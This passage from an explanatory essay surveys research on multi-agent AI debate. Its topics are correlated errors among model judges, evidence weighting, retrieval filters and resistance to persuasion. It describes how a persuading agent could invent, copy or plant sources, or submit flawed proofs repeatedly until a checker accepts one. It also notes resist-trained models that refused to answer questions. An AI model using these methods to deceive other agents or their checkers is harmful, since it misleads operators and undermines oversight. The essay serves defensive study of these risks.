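Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Where the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer appear to share a mistake. A tempting wrong option can also attract models that have nothing else in common. This second case is still a problem for an operator, because the models' agreement is poor evidence that the option is correct.

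To exclude agreement that comes only from accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the measure

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce. Across 130 models, the score rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

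*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides figures for newer models. Each model judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs with known answers. The table includes each panel's effective number of independent judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
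| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Suppose GPT, Claude and Grok all pick the same response. A judge that is right 92% of the time provides a likelihood ratio of 11.5, so three independent judges would make the odds 1,521 to 1 that the response is the right choice. With an effective number of 1.41 independent judges, the odds are about 31 to 1, and the chance that the unanimous panel is wrong rises from under 0.1% to about 3%.

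Adding the five small models doubled the frontier panel's effective number, because small models share few errors with frontier models. But the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok, so extra independence doesn't always make up for weaker members.

Evidence weighting can fail even when the sources are independent, because models share mistakes in reading. A defender can argue that the procedure doesn't need independent models. Two copies of one model that consult two separately compiled registers still bring in two pieces of evidence, but only if they read the registers correctly.

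In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is nearly the same job as checking whether a document supports a claim. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

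An operator can measure these correlations and discount for them, but must do so separately for each kind of task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse. A persuader that converts two agents out of five might produce this pattern, and the operator could not foresee it from measurements of honest debates.

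### Invented, copied and planted sources

Counting sources gives a persuader a reason to supply more of them, and if the system doesn't check them, invented sources can help the persuader more than its arguments would. Suppose two real documents support A, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the persuader cites three invented documents for B. If the system gives each invented document the same ratio, the odds are 27 to 9 for B. If the persuader had instead made a single unsupported argument, capped at a ratio of 1.5, the odds would have been 9 to 1.5 for A.

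False sources differ in how hard they are to detect:

- **Invented sources** fail as soon as someone tries to open them.
- **Copies under several names** open normally and contain what the persuader claims. Comparing the texts exposes exact copies, but reworded ones may pass as separate accounts.
- **Planted documents** sit in the collection that the agents search. Honest agents can find them on their own and cite them in good faith, so the transcript shows several agents introducing the claim separately.

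When documents may have been planted, a provenance check has to go back past the first agent that made a claim, to who published each document, when, and where the publisher got the information. The main benefit is that the 1/q limit can then apply to the whole set of documents. If there is a 10% chance that a persuader controls every document supporting B, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however many there are.

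#### A filter for retrieved documents

Wang, He and colleagues built a filter for systems that retrieve documents before answering (*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, ACM Web Conference 2026). Its design borrows from methods for tolerating Byzantine faults.

1. The system sends a question to several sources, each of which returns its five most relevant documents.
2. A server links documents with similar content and subject matter into a network.
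3. A trained model scores each document's credibility from 0 to 1, using its text, its links and the past reliability of its source.
4. A language model checks documents with middling scores for violations of common sense, and the system scores them again.
5. The system discards documents below a threshold and passes on the rest.
6. It updates each source's reliability, using a weighted average of the old value and the credibility of the source's latest documents.

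Two main attacks were tested, with fewer than half the sources malicious. In one, the attacker fabricates documents to support a chosen answer, and in the other, they alter details in otherwise ordinary documents. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers.

| Questions | Fabricated documents: no filter | With filter | Altered documents: no filter | With filter |
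|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | 78.8% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| Finance | 93.1% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 6.1% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 72.9% | 16.1% | 65.0% | 27.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions with several steps) | 50.5% | 12.4% | 58.1% | 23.0% |

These reductions are large, and the remaining attacks may be less effective than they appear in the table. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including any mistake that DeepSeek-V3 would have made without an attack.

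The filter is less suited to a persuader with many false sources. It treats agreement among sources as a sign of truth, and the researchers assume that malicious sources are a minority and act independently. One party that publishes under enough names breaks both assumptions. The proof that the filter is reliable also requires malicious documents to be clearly separable from honest ones, but the researchers' plots show altered documents mixed among the honest ones. The filter was also trained on documents altered by the same method as the test documents, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

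Over time, reliability scores separated honest sources from those that supplied altered or fabricated documents. On the medical questions, honest sources averaged 0.82 and sources of altered documents averaged 0.29. The gap was wider for fabricated documents, where honest sources averaged 0.89 and sources of fabrications averaged 0.02.

### Can a language model weigh evidence?

In most versions of the procedure, a language model reads the documents and decides what they support. Early models were poor judges of quality. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed question and two web passages with opposite answers, then measured how often the models chose each passage's answer. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a passage made little difference or made it less convincing. Adding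 a sentence that said the passage was about the question made it substantially more convincing. The models relied on a passage's relevance to the question, which a persuader can easily increase.

Current models are much better at recognising a reliable source, but not all of them act on that recognition. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented cases in which two sources disagreed and each had a record of how often its earlier reports were right. They swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points each model's choices moved. In other cases, they changed whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

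| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Accuracy after trusted verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 100% |

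All six models could identify the source with the better record. GPT-6 Sol then always followed that source, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records completely. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence and hardly at all to records. GPT-6 Sol responded very little to independence, but it may still be able to recognise copies, because always following the better record left little room for anything else to change its choice. Even if it can, a persuader with a good record might gain from having its claim repeated in a debate.

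Asking a model to rate the trustworthiness of evidence may not be enough to improve answers. In a small test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated retrieved documents for trustworthiness before gpt-oss-20b rewrote its answers. The TruthfulQA score barely changed, going from 85.03 to 85.19.

Explicit rules for weighing evidence worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a structured record of the evidence. Adding a principle for weighing it increased the effect of source records by 39 and 47 points, but a smaller Qwen model didn't respond in the same way. These results support the proposal to fix likelihood ratios in advance and use the language model only to extract and check claims.

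The last column of the table gives the best reason to put checking before counting. When a trusted record settled the question, nearly all the models reached the right answer, even though they had weighed the unsettled evidence in very different ways. But the models didn't have to find that record or decide whether to trust it, and a real checker has to do both.

### When there is no outside source

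In mathematics and logic, there may be no source document to trace. An agent that has proved a result can point only to its proof, and ten agents repeating a different answer don't weaken that proof. A false statement can't have a valid proof, so a proof known to be valid has an infinite likelihood ratio. Usually, though, the group knows only that a checker accepted the proof, which is weaker evidence.

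The likelihood ratio then depends on the checker's error rates. If it accepts 95% of valid proofs and 5% of flawed ones, an accepted proof has a ratio of 19. Suppose there are two possible answers, and four agents support the one the proof doesn't. Each agent is right 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of 4, but their errors overlap so much that together they provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent agents. Their combined ratio is 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8, so the single checked proof outweighs all four agents.

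A persuader can also submit proofs repeatedly. If the checker has a 5% chance of accepting each flawed proof and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 flawed proofs passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An accepted proof that took up to 20 attempts therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The system has to limit attempts, or at least record rejected proofs and take them into account.

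A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, would remove most of this risk. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Many arguments in law or medicine can't be put in this form, but they often contain a calculation or deduction that a checker can isolate.

For such questions, the procedure should try to verify arguments before counting their origins. A verified argument should count on its merits, even if only one agent offers it. Counting origins matters for arguments that nobody can verify.

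### The lone agent with the right answer

One agent may be right while all the others share a mistake. Every rule that protects a group from a lone persuader can also suppress this agent's answer, because the two look alike at the start of a debate. A filter such as W-MSR, which removes the least popular answer, would remove the right one in this case.

Evidence weighting gives the lone agent's answer more weight than a plain count of independent votes would. Suppose four agents answer B, one answers A, and each is right 80% of the time.

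| How the group counts | Odds for A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent votes | 4 to 256 | 0.02 |
| Four B votes with an error correlation of 0.56 | 4 to 7.9 | 0.34 |
| The same, plus one verified source for A with a ratio of 3 | 12 to 7.9 | 0.60 |

Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among GPT, Claude and Grok. Discounting the majority's shared errors gives the lone agent a chance, but it still needs evidence that others can check to win. If it has only an insight that nobody can verify, capping the weight of that insight at 1.5 makes its position worse.

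Checking may fail this agent too if the checker shares the majority's mistake. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong also marks the right answer as wrong. Judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. In one case reported by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 51% to 41%.

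Showing the checker only a claim and its source helps here too, because a model that couldn't have found the answer may still be able to confirm one step towards it. The checker should also come from a different model family than the majority where possible.

Keeping a strong agent's answer can help more than adding votes. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the panel of nine on two of three sets of questions, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. On the third, the panel led by 0.2 points. But an operator has to know which judge is best, and Kohli used the correct answers to identify it.

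### The price of resistance

Training an agent to resist persuasion can also stop it from accepting corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal measured this effect in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) and found a way to reduce it.

The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions while playing different roles, such as a persuader that appeals to logic or a listener that resists. Each turn branched into several possible replies. A reply scored one point if its answer was correct, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. One version learned only from examples of resisting wrong answers, another only from examples of accepting right ones, and a third from an equal mix.

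In the test, half the messages challenged a right answer and half corrected a wrong one.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
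| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the smaller Llama only to resist challenges doubled the share of right answers it kept, but cut the share of corrections it accepted by two-thirds. This is a net benefit only if more than about 59% of the challenges it meets are wrong. In a group with one persuader and several competent colleagues, the share may well be lower. After the same training, the larger model kept fewer of its right answers and accepted fewer corrections. Its results also varied widely between training runs, some of which produced a model that refused to answer questions.

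Balanced training improved both abilities in the two Llama models, but it produced less resistance than resist-only training. In a separate test with persistent misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted false claims 60.8% of the time, the resist-only version 15.1% and the balanced version 22.7%. However, the balanced version worked better with another model. When it was paired with an untrained 8B model, the pair's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 71.7% for two untrained models, and accuracy depended much less on which model spoke first.

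Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what makes a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision about 96% of the time. So the model does not simply defer to whoever sounds confident, but it can still go wrong when a false answer seems plausible or the truth seems unlikely. A persuader might exploit this by arguing for a false answer that the model finds plausible.

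The later adversarial training by Ju and colleagues didn't lower average accuracy in honest debates, but average accuracy doesn't measure how often the trained agents accepted a correction.

Evidence weighting has a similar drawback, because it also caps the weight of uncheckable arguments from honest agents. This does the most harm on questions that depend on judgement, where a knowledgeable agent may be right without being able to cite anything.

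### The cost of checking

Tracing and checking claims takes time and model calls. In a debate between three agents with two exchanges, the agents write nine responses. If each first answer contains four separate claims, splitting the answers into claims takes three more calls and checking the twelve claims takes another twelve, for a total of 24. The checks may also use more computation than the debate responses if the checker has to read long documents. Wang and colleagues do not report how much computation their filter uses, but with ten sources it would have 50 documents to compare and score for every question.

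The filter also makes mistakes. On the medical questions with altered documents, it misclassified about 3% of one class of documents (honest or malicious) and 6% of the other. Without the common-sense check, which requires extra model calls, the error rates were 11% and 20%.

The operator also needs questions with known answers to set likelihood ratios and measure correlations. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples for each new set of questions to choose between voting rules. In tests on eight sets, all without a persuader, their method always chose a plain majority vote, so labelling gave no improvement over using that simplest rule from the start.

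Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. In Kohli's panel, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and all nine to 2.18. If checkers are as correlated as GPT, Claude and Grok, a second raises the effective number of independent checkers from 1 to 1.28, and a third raises it to 1.41. Opening the original document or running a calculation may add more than another model's opinion.

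To reduce the work, a program can also merge repeated claims before anyone checks them, and the group can skip further exchanges if they bring in no new evidence. The operator can also skip checks that can't affect the result. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1.5 for A, and verifying the only argument for B could raise its ratio from 1.5 to at most 4. A would still win by at least 9 to 4, so the operator can leave that argument unchecked.
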